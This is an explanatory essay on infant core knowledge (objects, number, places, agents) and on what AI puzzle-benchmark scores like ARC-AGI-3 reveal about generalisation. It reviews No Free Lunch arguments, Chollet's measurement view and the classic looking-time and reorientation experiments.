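# Infant core knowledge and what AI benchmark scores show about generalisation

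## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Core knowledge is a theory in developmental psychology that human knowledge begins with a few specialised systems that infants use to represent basic features of their surroundings. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024) counts six: places, objects, agents (things that act by themselves to reach goals), social beings, number and geometry. She thinks children learn so quickly because they start with these systems.

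Artificial intelligence researchers have also taken up the theory. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed core knowledge as the common ground for comparing people with machines, and published a set of puzzles based on it. The proposal rests on the argument that a machine can match a person's test score after vast training and still lack the person's ability to cope with something new.

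A small game called ls20 is a good test case. It belongs to ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the puzzle sets that grew out of Chollet's proposal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes each screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. A person looking at the opening screen of ls20 sees a character, walls, a room and something to reach, and typically finishes the level in about 10 actions.

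Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave the same level to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a table of 4,096 numbers. The model took between 200 and 300 actions, many of them collisions with walls, and never reached the goal. When Banwait replaced the table with a picture of the same board, the number of actions fell to between 12 and 24. This was a single trial on one level, by an independent researcher whose own game-playing system rests on the idea that perception is the bottleneck, so the numbers only illustrate the problem. The model had the same rules and the same board in both runs, but only the run with the table looks like a failure of intelligence.

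### Terms

A prior is anything a learner brings to a task before seeing that task's data, whether innate or acquired. A tendency to see a row of grey squares as a wall is a prior, and so is knowledge gained from a childhood of playing Nintendo games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 games. One player took an object for a Mario-style teleport pipe, then dropped the idea when evidence from the game did not support it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sorts human priors into reflexes, general habits of learning (such as expecting causes) and knowledge about the world (such as what counts as an object). He argues that when people and machines take the same test, only their knowledge about the world needs to match, and that the test should measure their habits of learning.

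An inductive bias is a learning system's built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. When an adult points at an animal and says "rabbit", the word could mean the ear, but children favour the whole animal. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this example and looks for such biases in neural networks that hold no explicit rules. A network can carry a bias in the starting values of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and earlier training can set those values. "Built-in" therefore means present before the current task, whether or not an engineer wrote the bias by hand.

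Generalisation is doing well on cases that differ from those a system learned from, and it comes in degrees. Chollet's example of the weak kind is a program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many similar ones. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show a much stronger kind. People generalise further still, to tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met. Chollet also wants to take the developer's knowledge into account, because if an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program's success on that puzzle is the engineer's achievement.

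A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known right answers and a scoring rule. Pretraining is a model's initial, general training on very large amounts of data, before it is applied to a particular task. By the definition above, whatever a model retains from pretraining is a prior for the next task, so a language model in 2026 starts a new task with about as much prior knowledge as a learner can have.

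### No Free Lunch

The usual argument that learners need priors is based on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learner does better than any other, or better than guessing, when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the argument with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning someone predicts, from earlier mornings only, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method must fix a guess for each possible record (no record yet, two possible records after one day, four after two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes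 in one history. Its average error rate is therefore (0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1) ÷ 8, which is one half. This is because, for any given method, each history produces a different pattern of hits and misses, and there are exactly eight possible patterns. Someone who expects tomorrow's bowl to resemble today's does no better, on average, than someone who expects the opposite.

Averaging over all eight histories as equally likely assumes that past bowls carry no information about future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept a more modest lesson, that no method that works from data alone succeeds everywhere. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, and it does well where the bias fits the world.

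Chollet takes the theorem as support for the view that people's ability to learn comes from innate assumptions, and adds that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people easily find near-optimal short routes through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Almost all possible data are incompressible by this measure. A random string has at most a 1 in 512 chance of being reproducible by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data compress easily, even across otherwise unrelated fields. Goldblum and colleagues reshaped tables of airline delays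 and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, and the networks still generalised. Even language models with random, untrained parameters gave simple number sequences a higher probability than complex ones. On this evidence, one flexible learner with a general bias towards simplicity can handle many problems.

The theorem shows that a good learner needs some assumptions, but it doesn't show that they must be about objects, places and agents. That more specific claim needs evidence from infants, adults or machines.

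### The argument and the evidence it needs

The argument runs as follows.

1. Infants have concepts of lasting objects, of places, of number and of agents with goals.
2. These concepts explain much of the speed with which people learn new tasks.
3. Machines reach the same scores by another route, chiefly through far more data.
4. Equal scores therefore do not show an equal power to generalise.

Evidence about infants' core knowledge comes mostly from how long they look at possible and impossible events. Supporting evidence comes from animals such as newly hatched chicks, whose experience researchers can control.

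Linking those concepts to the speed of adult learning takes different evidence, since a concept present at four months could contribute little to learning at thirty years. The direct test is to redraw a game so that its walls and ladders no longer look like walls and ladders, keep the rules the same, and measure how much people slow down. A rival explanation is that adults learn quickly because they have decades of experience. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) treats innate knowledge and experience as compatible, and the think-aloud recordings show that players used experience, drawing analogies to things outside the game in 37 of 144 successful playthroughs. That figure doesn't show how much each contributes, because core knowledge, on Spelke's account, operates unconsciously, and a player who relied on it at every step would be unable to report doing so.

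Whether machines take a different route depends on where one starts counting their experience. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with several kinds of program on twelve unfamiliar grid games. Programs that learned each game from scratch by trial and error needed orders of magnitude more play than people did. Large language models trained to reason step by step needed about as many moves as people to find their first win on a level, although the best of them solved 65% of levels and people solved 75%. But these models had already learned from a large quantity of data in pretraining. The researchers' software also gave them each scene as a list of objects with colours and positions, and in the main condition the instructions included general hints about grid games. The software had therefore already divided each scene into objects, which is part of what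 core knowledge is supposed to do for a person.

Heavy training can also cover material very similar to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop in which a model generates puzzles like those in a benchmark, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. Most test puzzles are then similar to something in the training data, so the model needs to adapt very little to solve them.

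The argument's last step is that scores don't show how well a system generalises, because people and AI systems acquire skills by different routes. This step rests more on logic than on experiment. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations together with good responses and, in any new situation, looks up the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, it could play any video game well, but its ability to generalise would remain as slight as it was at the start. Chollet says that unlimited data or unlimited priors let developers "buy" skill. We can infer general ability from a person's good chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the person had to learn it, but we can't infer it from a chess program's.

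The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than people sometimes claim. It establishes that equal scores do not show equal generalisation, not that the machine generalises worse. To find out whether it does, researchers need to use test problems very different from the training data, or examine how the machine got its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does the second, using puzzles based on core knowledge to examine whether the rules that models and people state match the intended idea or a surface pattern.

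### Three claims that need separating

Discussions of core knowledge and AI often fail to separate three claims: that the concepts are innate, that general learning needs them, and that benchmark scores are misleading when a machine lacks them. Each can be true while the others are false.

Innate means present without having been learned from experience of the thing in question, which is a stronger claim than present early. Spelke makes the stronger claim, that the systems work at birth. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, is less strict. Its *ARC-AGI Series* describes the concepts as "present at birth or acquired very early", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says children acquire them "typically before age four", by which time a child can have learned an enormous amount. The difference hardly affects the fairness of a test, which only requires that everyone who takes it already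 has the concepts, but it is very important for working out whether a machine could learn them too.

Even if the concepts are innate in people, machines may not need them. Evolution may have given infants a head start that a system with more data can do without. Or machines may need the concepts but be able to learn them from video or text, so nobody would have to build them in. Chollet argued in 2019 that developers should hard-code them.

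The claim about scores depends on neither of these. It requires only that the test-takers differ in priors or experience. Extra knowledge or practice inflates a score. Missing knowledge lowers it, and Chollet says that systems with fewer priors than the test assumes are "at a disadvantage". A reasoning test in English would understate the reasoning ability of a person who reads only Korean, and ls20 presented as a table of numbers may understate a model's ability in much the same way. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) finds this pattern in static ARC-type puzzles. In one of its error counts, misread grids accounted for 32 of 38 failures and faulty reasoning for the other 6.

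The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, at least about its own games, and concludes that reading the grid was never the obstacle. It bases this on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored zero on a variant of one game, then 97.1% once researchers had wrapped it in software with a handcrafted strategy. This result doesn't settle the question, because a handcrafted strategy may also include guidance on what to look for. Scores can also depend on memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the surrounding software preserved its earlier reasoning between turns.

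### Who holds which view

The argument draws on Spelke's account of infants and Chollet's account of measurement. Brenden Lake and Joshua Tenenbaum, cognitive scientists who build computer models of human learning, argue that machines will learn as people do only if they start with something like an infant's grasp of physics and other minds. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that AI needs more innate machinery than its developers have been willing to give it.

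On the other side, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that throughout the history of AI, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that machines need common sense about the physical world but expects them to acquire most of it by observation, as he believes infants do. Learning theorists of infancy, including Jeffrey Elman and Linda Smith, dispute the argument's basic premise. They attribute infants' apparent concepts to general learning from the rich experience that even a few months of life provide.

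## Experiments on what infants expect of objects, number, places and agents

Each of Spelke's six systems deals with one kind of thing. The object system represents solid bodies that hold together and move along unbroken paths. The place system represents the distances and directions of the surfaces around a moving person or animal. The number system gives a rough sense of how many things a set contains. The system for forms, which the *Précis* also lists as geometry, represents the shapes and functions people use to recognise kinds of things, such as trees. The agent system represents beings that cause their own movements and act efficiently to reach goals. The system for social beings represents individuals who share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds.

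Spelke thinks the six core knowledge systems share several features. Where researchers have looked, other animals have them too, so they are probably ancient. They appear early and work in the same way throughout life. They start up automatically when someone attends to the right kind of thing, and explicit beliefs don't change them. She places them between perception and belief because they are fast and involuntary, like perception, but concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the intention behind an action. She thinks these features are linked. A system that very different species inherited from a distant common ancestor must be abstract enough to work in all their habitats, and a system that general will be useful at any age.

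She says the evidence is clearest for objects, places and number, and most limited for forms. Her description also fits some abilities that she leaves out. One-month-olds and macaques both hear speech sounds as belonging to separate categories, so that ability is also early, ancient and automatic. The shared features therefore don't determine what counts as core knowledge, and the case for each system depends on the experiments in its own domain.

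### How a looking-time test works

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that young infants do not know that hidden objects still exist. If someone covers a toy with a cloth, an infant younger than about nine months does not try to lift the cloth, even though the infant can grasp both. Critics replied that the infant might know where the toy is but be unable to plan the two actions needed to get it. To separate knowledge from planning, researchers needed a test in which infants only had to look.

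Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised an experiment that became the model for many others. Twenty-one infants, on average 5 months and 12 days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lying flat on the stage floor swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes of looking. The researchers repeated the event until the infant's looking time over three trials in a row was half or less of what it had been over the first three, which took about seven trials. Psychologists call this decline habituation and usually take it to mean that the infant has absorbed the event and lost interest.

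Next, a yellow box appeared behind the flat screen, and the infant saw two new events in alternation, usually three times each. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished, then returned to reveal the box in its original place. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch to a second, identical stage without a box. Parents wore glasses that blocked their view. The observers who timed the infant's gaze could not see the stage and did not know the order of events.

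This violation-of-expectation test compares how long infants look at an event that fits an expectation and at one that breaks it. If the hidden box no longer exists for the infant, only the screen's movement matters, and the infant should look longer at the possible event because the 120-degree swing is new and the 180-degree swing is familiar. If the infant remembers the box and expects solid things not to pass through each other, the infant should instead look longer at the impossible event.

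The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000. With 22 other infants, the researchers put the box to one side, where it could not block the screen. These infants had no overall preference, so the first group did not look longer simply because the screen swung further. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reports the same preference for the impossible event at four and a half months. Among infants of three and a half months, only those who habituated quickly showed it.

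These experiments measure only how many seconds infants look. Researchers infer that the infants looked longer because something surprised them, and that the surprise was about a solid, hidden box. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, accept such inferences only where the experiment has appropriate controls. Much of the dispute since 1985 has been about whether the controls were good enough.

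### The familiarity objection

Infants who have not finished taking in an event often look longer at it than at a new one, and only later come to prefer the new one. In the rotating-screen test, the impossible event contains the familiar 180-degree swing, so a preference for the familiar would make infants look longer at it, just as knowing that objects are solid would.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this in a simple model. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, s the effect of a change in the screen's movement, b the effect of a block appearing or disappearing, and v the effect of impossibility. An effect adds to looking time when the change or the impossibility is present, and subtracts from it otherwise. After habituation to a bare 180-degree swing, the predictions are:

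- impossible event: L − s + b + v
- possible event: L + s + b − v

The difference between them is 2v − 2s. The original design can't show whether a positive difference arises because impossibility holds infants' attention (v above zero) or only because infants prefer the familiar swing (v zero, s negative).

Bogartz and colleagues therefore habituated three groups of 12 infants to three different events, then showed every infant all the events. For infants habituated to the 120-degree swing, the 180-degree swing is new, so the contribution of s to the difference changes sign while that of v stays the same. Adding v to the model barely improved its fit. In the group that repeated the 1985 conditions, infants looked at the possible event for an average of 18.7 seconds and the impossible event for 13.9, the reverse of the original result, though the difference was not statistically reliable.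 In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had only three habituation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seven. In the same year, Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen drew a similar conclusion from a study of eight-month-olds.

Marshall Haith, another critic, suggested instead that a short-lived afterimage of the box might explain the result, even if infants know nothing about hidden objects. Bogartz and colleagues also mention this possibility. But the screen took about three seconds to reach the box after hiding it, which is a long time for an afterimage to last.

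Defenders of the original reading have several answers to the familiarity account. The infants who saw the box off to one side had also habituated to the 180-degree swing, so if infants preferred the familiar, this group should have looked longer at that swing too, and overall they did not. This answer is weaker than it looks, because those who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials, and the 1985 paper analyses the two experiments separately, without testing whether their results differ. The results from three-and-a-half-month-olds are also hard for the familiarity account to explain. Fast habituators should be the first to tire of the old swing, yet they were the ones who looked longer at the impossible event. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) left out the habituation phase in tests with other hiding events, and four-month-olds still looked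 longer at the impossible outcome.

The critics' evidence has limits. With 12 infants per group and one trial per event, Bogartz and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect of impossibility. They explain the 1985 result by dividing their 12 repeat-condition infants into seven who preferred the new swing and five who preferred the old one. Unsurprisingly, the five looked longer at the event with the old swing. The researchers did show that such preferences varied with infants' total looking time, so the split was not pure noise. Even so, the rotating screen is poor evidence on its own that infants represent hidden objects. The case is much stronger when it draws on many displays that don't share the same flaw.

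Looking times can also give consistent results across laboratories. In 2020 ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories, reported that more than 2,300 infants in 67 laboratories looked longer, on average, when looking triggered baby talk than when it triggered ordinary adult speech. This experiment tested a preference, though, so it doesn't establish whether longer looking at an impossible event reveals an expectation.

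### Cohesion, continuity and contact

Spelke summarises infants' knowledge of objects in three principles. Cohesion means that an object holds together as it moves and stays separate from other objects. Continuity means that an object follows an unbroken path and does not pass through other objects. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion only when they touch.

The evidence for cohesion comes from cases in which infants and adults perceive the same scene differently. *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments in which infants of three and five months saw two touching objects that differed in colour, texture and shape. An adult immediately sees two objects. Judging by where they looked and reached, the infants saw two only when the objects moved separately, and saw one when the objects stood still or moved together.

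Philip Kellman and Spelke found the same reliance on motion with a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. After habituating to a stationary rod, four-month-olds looked equally at a whole rod and at two short pieces with a gap, as if they had no expectation about the hidden part. If the two visible ends had moved back and forth together, infants treated the rod as a single connected object. They did so even when their chair moved with the rod, which kept the rod's image in the same place in their field of view. Infants must therefore have been responding to the rod's movement through the room rather than across the eye.

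Continuity also guides infants' judgements of how many objects there are. When objects appear alternately from behind two screens and nothing crosses the gap, infants look longer if removing the screens reveals only one object. Fei Xu and Susan Carey used a single screen, with a toy duck emerging from one side and a child's shoe from the other. Ten-month-olds showed no sign of expecting two objects behind it. They noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe, because they looked longer at the two alternating than at two identical shoes, but they did not use that difference to work out how many objects there were.

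Baillargeon and colleagues cite experiments on contact by the psychologist Alan Leslie, which suggested that infants expect an object to start moving only when another object touches it.

A general attraction to novelty doesn't easily explain this mixture of success and failure. Infants notice the obvious change from duck to shoe, yet it doesn't affect how many objects they expect, whereas the far less conspicuous lack of movement across a gap does. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because an infant may look equally long at two outcomes for many reasons, including boredom. But the failures recur with different displays, and the results of the reaching studies match those of the looking studies.

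### Adding and subtracting dolls

Karen Wynn, then at the University of Arizona, applied the method to number in 1992. Education Week's *Q & A* (1992) reports that she tested 64 five-month-olds in total. Some infants saw one doll on a stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen and left empty. The screen then dropped to show either two dolls or one. Other infants began with two dolls and saw the hand take one away. Both groups looked longer at the wrong answer, which was one doll after 1 + 1 and two dolls after 2 − 1. Down To Earth's *And now calculating babies* describes a further test in which 16 infants saw 1 + 1 produce either two dolls or three, and looked longer at three. Wynn concluded that the infants had worked out the exact result and were not just expecting some change.

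The familiarity objection applies here as well. The infant first sees one doll in the addition problem and two in the subtraction problem, and in each case the wrong answer is the same number the infant saw first. An infant who preferred the first display would therefore look longer at the wrong answer both times. That preference can't explain the three-doll result, because neither two nor three dolls matches the first display. Critics explain that result by a second tendency, to look longer when there are more things on the stage.

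Whatever its explanation, the effect has been replicated fairly well. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, described Wynn's finding as often replicated. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, pooled 12 studies with 550 infants and found a reliable difference in looking time of about a third of a standard deviation, although some of their checks suggested that this estimate was inflated because failed studies had gone unpublished. The meta-analysis can't show why infants look longer at wrong answers, because most of the pooled studies share Wynn's basic design.

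It is also unclear whether the infants were using number at all. Simon, Hespos and Rochat, in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, repeated Wynn's experiment and added outcomes in which a doll's identity had changed. Infants responded to the impossible number of dolls regardless of such changes. The researchers thought this was consistent with arithmetic, but they also raised the possibility that infants were using only their knowledge of how physical objects behave. Uller and colleagues, in *What representations might underlie infant numerical knowledge*, distinguish two explanations. Infants might have a mental symbol for "two", or they might keep one mental record for each object behind the screen and notice when a record has no matching object, which requires no concept of number.

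In one version of the test, the dolls stood on a rotating tray, so infants could not predict where each would be. They still looked longer at the wrong totals. This rules out the idea that infants were checking particular spots on the stage, but they could still have been tracking two individual things.

Spelke's theory puts Wynn's result closer to objects than to number. She distinguishes the object system, which can follow about three things at once, from an approximate number system that compares larger sets and depends on the ratio between them. Wynn never used more than three dolls, which is within the object system's limit. At six months infants can tell 4 from 8, while newborns need a ratio of about three to one. Scalp recordings of brain activity support the division. In both infants and adults, the response grew as the number of dots rose from one to three, but not from 8 to 24.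 A change in number produced a response only among the larger sets. Larger sets also provide better evidence for number. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, infants look longer when ten remain than when five do.

### Rooms and walls

Research on places began with rats. In the 1980s Ken Cheng showed rats where food was buried in a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. The walls differed in brightness, and each corner had its own pattern and smell, but the rats still searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally.

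Those two corners have the same shape. If the correct corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the opposite one, and the other two corners have the reverse. A disoriented animal that relies on shape alone will therefore choose the correct corner half the time. The rats could have used a single distinctive wall to tell the two corners apart, but they ignored it.

Linda Hermer and Spelke adapted this test for children. *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children* (Hermer and Spelke, 1994) reported that adults reorient by both shape and landmarks, while young children, like rats, use only shape. *Modularity and development* (Hermer and Spelke, 1996) describes the room, which measured 4 by 6.25 feet (about 1.2 by 1.9 metres). It had white fabric walls, an identical red panel in each corner, symmetrically placed lights and steady noise from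 overhead to mask outside sounds. In one condition, bright blue cloth covered one of the short walls.

Sixteen children aged 18 to 24 months took part. A parent hid a toy behind one of the corner panels, picked the child up, covered the child's eyes and turned around at least four times. The parent then put the child down facing a wall the experimenter had chosen, and stood where neither their position nor their gaze would reveal the correct corner. Sixteen adults did a similar task, turning themselves at least ten times with their eyes closed. The table shows where people searched first on their first three trials in each room.

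| | Correct corner | Opposite corner, same shape | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, all-white room | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, one blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Toddlers, all-white room | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Toddlers, one blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |

In the white room, toddlers and adults mostly chose the two corners with the right shape, but couldn't tell which of the two was correct. This also shows that the turning had disoriented them, since anyone who had kept their bearings would have gone to the correct corner. With the blue wall, adults almost always chose correctly, but toddlers did no better than before, even though they found the toy, or saw where it was, at the end of every trial.

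The toddlers' use of shape is surprising because the long walls were only about one and a half times the length of the short ones, nobody pointed this out, and the children had to remember which wall was on the left while someone spun them around. Adults also used the room's shape but were largely unaware of it. All 12 adults the researchers asked mentioned the blue wall, but only one spontaneously mentioned the shape of the room, and many thought they had guessed at random in the white room.

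Hermer and Spelke tested whether the children had failed to notice the blue wall or had forgotten it. They had children play peekaboo with the blue cloth beforehand, or play with a large toy truck and a bear that then served as landmarks. Neither helped. They then hid the toy inside one of two boxes with very different colours and patterns, in opposite corners of the room. Disoriented children chose the correct box on 40 of their first 64 searches, which was not reliably better than chance. Other children, who kept their bearings while an experimenter moved the boxes, were right on 52 of 64.

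In a final variation, children saw the toy go into one of two boxes. A parent spun them as before, but then carried them out of the room, where the two boxes sat side by side on the floor. The children reliably chose the correct box. So they still remembered what it looked like after being spun, and had failed to use that memory only when they had to work out which way they were facing.

Hermer and Spelke concluded that reorientation depends on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a module, a mental process that does one job and has access to only some of what the mind knows. They suggest it evolved this way because the large-scale shape of a landscape seldom changes, while snow, scents and movable objects alter its surface all the time. The disoriented children's score of 40 out of 64 weakens their case a little, because it is in the direction expected if the children used the patterns,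 and a study of only 16 children could have missed a weak effect.

### Which surfaces count as walls

Lee and Spelke (2008) tested whether disoriented four-year-olds reorient by the shape of a room's walls because the walls are large, block the view or block movement. The children could reorient by a rectangle of surfaces low enough to see over and step over. They failed when the rectangle was marked out by large, stable columns or by lines on the floor. Lee and Spelke concluded that children reorient by extended, three-dimensional surfaces, regardless of how the child might use them.

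In another series of experiments that Spelke describes, Sang Ah Lee and colleagues made a square room appear slightly rectangular by putting larger dots on some walls than on others. Children reoriented as if the room were rectangular. When the same dots made a slightly rectangular room appear square, children failed to reorient. They also could not use differences in pattern that had no effect on apparent distance, such as dots on some walls and plain grey on others.

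This is a problem for view matching, one of the simpler alternatives. In the view-matching theories covered by *Getting Our Bearings* (2020), an overview of the field, a lost animal represents no geometry and just turns or moves until its view matches a remembered one. A dotted wall and a grey wall look very different, so a child who matched views should have been able to use the difference.

### The larger room

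The claim that toddlers ignore coloured walls did not hold in a larger room. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and Janellen Huttenlocher tested toddlers in a space of 8 by 12 feet, four times the area of the original. Cheng and Newcombe report in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* that these toddlers searched the correct corner much more often than the opposite one, which shows that they used the coloured wall.

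Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe (2002), in *Children's Use of Landmarks*, then tested young children in rooms of both sizes. In the small room, four-year-olds chose the correct corner 35% of the time and the opposite one 41%. In the large room, the figures were 57% and 23%. According to Miller (2009), researchers have since reported similar effects of room size in other animals.

Learmonth, Newcombe and colleagues (2008), in *Why size counts*, ran five experiments to find the reason. It seemed to matter that the small room restricts children's movement and that its landmarks are close by. A nearby landmark is a poor guide to direction because its bearing changes within a few steps, while a distant landmark's bearing changes little. Children also succeeded at a younger age when the toy was right next to the landmark. The researchers favour a theory of adaptive combination, in which people weight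 every available cue by how useful it has proved, and shape has a high weight in small rooms.

The design of the task matters as well as size. Nardini and colleagues (2008) changed the task to remove what they saw as a bias towards solutions based on shape, and found that children aged 18 to 24 months could use wall colours to reorient. In the original room, a child who uses only shape finds the toy on about half the first tries, which may be often enough that the child doesn't try anything else.

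These results also count against the idea that language lets people combine information that separate modules hold, in thoughts such as "left of the blue wall". Spelke's group proposed this after finding that children start to use the coloured wall in the small room at around six. Cheng and Newcombe object that toddlers, who can say very little, already succeed in the large room, and Gouteux and Spelke (2001) note that non-human primates use both kinds of information. But critics of the language theory have not explained why adults who must repeat a stream of speech while they search stop using the coloured wall.

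Nativists respond by keeping the module and adding a second process. Lee and colleagues (2006) argue that a disoriented child first recovers direction from the shape of the surroundings alone. Separately, the child can learn that the toy is at a particular landmark and head straight for it, without using the landmark to work out which way they are facing. Adults also seem to have two such systems. Brain imaging in virtual environments shows different activity when people navigate by the layout's boundaries than when they navigate by landmark objects.

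Lee and Spelke (2010) accept the evidence on room size and add that children rely on shape alone when the room is small, when the hiding place stands away from the walls, and when children cannot explore the whole space. The two-process theory can explain all of this, but the original argument for a module was that colour had no effect on a lost child's search. Once a second process lets colour affect the search, search patterns alone are much weaker evidence for the module, and the theory's proponents need to specify in advance when the second process will operate.

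The evidence still supports a narrower but substantial claim. Disoriented children readily use the layout of extended surfaces, without training and mostly without awareness, but they use colour and pattern only under favourable conditions. Researchers still dispute whether this reflects a sealed-off module or a strong default weighting. The children were at least 18 months old, so these experiments can't establish what young infants know about places.

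### Goals and efficient action

In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested how infants interpret a person's reach. Each infant watched an arm reach across a small stage and grasp one of two toys, for example a bear rather than a ball, until the infant had habituated. The toys then changed places. In one test event, the arm followed the same path as before and grasped the ball. In the other, it followed a new path and grasped the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the arm grasped the ball, although the arm's movement had not changed. They had apparently understood the original reach as directed at the bear rather than at its location. Infants of five or six months gave similar results.

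An infant could do this merely by associating a hand with a bear. To test whether any moving thing would have the same effect, Woodward showed other infants an inanimate object touching the toy instead of a hand, and they did not show the same preference for the change of toy. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list later versions in which the person picks up the toy, or a whole agent moves towards its target without reaching.

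Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and pick up objects, look equally at the two test events. This could be because they have no notion of goals, or because they have one but don't know that people usually reach for objects rather than places. Spelke takes the second view, since three-month-olds quickly learn what a particular person is after when given suitable evidence. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, argue that infants can work out such goals before they have done any reaching themselves.

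György Gergely and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants also expect agents to act efficiently, using circles on a screen as the agents. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. With the barrier gone, the small circle either made the same jump or went straight to the large one. Infants looked longer at the needless jump, although they had already seen that movement many times.

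A preference for the familiar could produce this result, as it could with the rotating screen, but this experiment has a better control. Other infants saw the same jump with no barrier from the start, so the jump was equally familiar to them but had never been efficient. They showed no such preference at the test.

Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke found a similar pattern in three-month-olds in 2019. Infants watched someone reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up when touched. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer at the same roundabout reach than at a direct one. When the researchers altered the videos so that the object lit up without being touched, the preference disappeared. The arm moved the same way in both versions, so the familiarity or novelty of its movements can't explain the difference. The infants seem to have expected efficiency only from someone who had made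 something happen.

By ten months infants can also infer how much an agent wants something from the effort it makes to get it. They watched an agent make more effort to reach one target than another. When both targets were then equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, if the agent went to the one for which it had made less effort.

Infants' understanding of how people interact seems to develop later. Ten-month-olds expect two people in conversation to turn and face each other, and younger infants don't. In one set of studies, even three-month-olds looked more at a puppet that had helped another up a hill than at one that had not, and many psychologists took this as an early preference for kindness. Spelke is cautious about that interpretation because the helper also ended a string of failures and made something new happen, which may be enough to interest infants.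 A later test seems to support her caution. In 2024 ManyBabies reported that infants in 37 laboratories reached for the helper, rather than the character that had got in the way, only about half the time.

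## Evidence on which of these expectations are innate and which are learned

The youngest infants in the experiments on hidden objects and efficient reaching were about three months old. By that age, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had more than 700 hours of looking, with many chances to see solid things pass behind others and reappear. In *Origins of Knowledge*, Versace and Vallortigara (2015) therefore consider findings from infants of this age compatible with either rapid learning or the maturation of an ability that needs no learning.

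An ability that appears late may still be innate. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues built a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, with glass over both so that no animal could fall. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark needed a few days to adjust to light, and at first they walked on both sides. Spelke points out that the cats then began to avoid the deep side, although they had only ever walked on it safely.

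An ability present at birth may have been learned. Newborns prefer their mother's voice and their native language, both of which they heard in the womb. Ducklings approach the calls of their own species partly because they heard their own calls inside the egg. Streri, de Hevia and colleagues (2013), in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?*, call an ability innate if the environment only reveals it, and learned if the environment has to instruct it.

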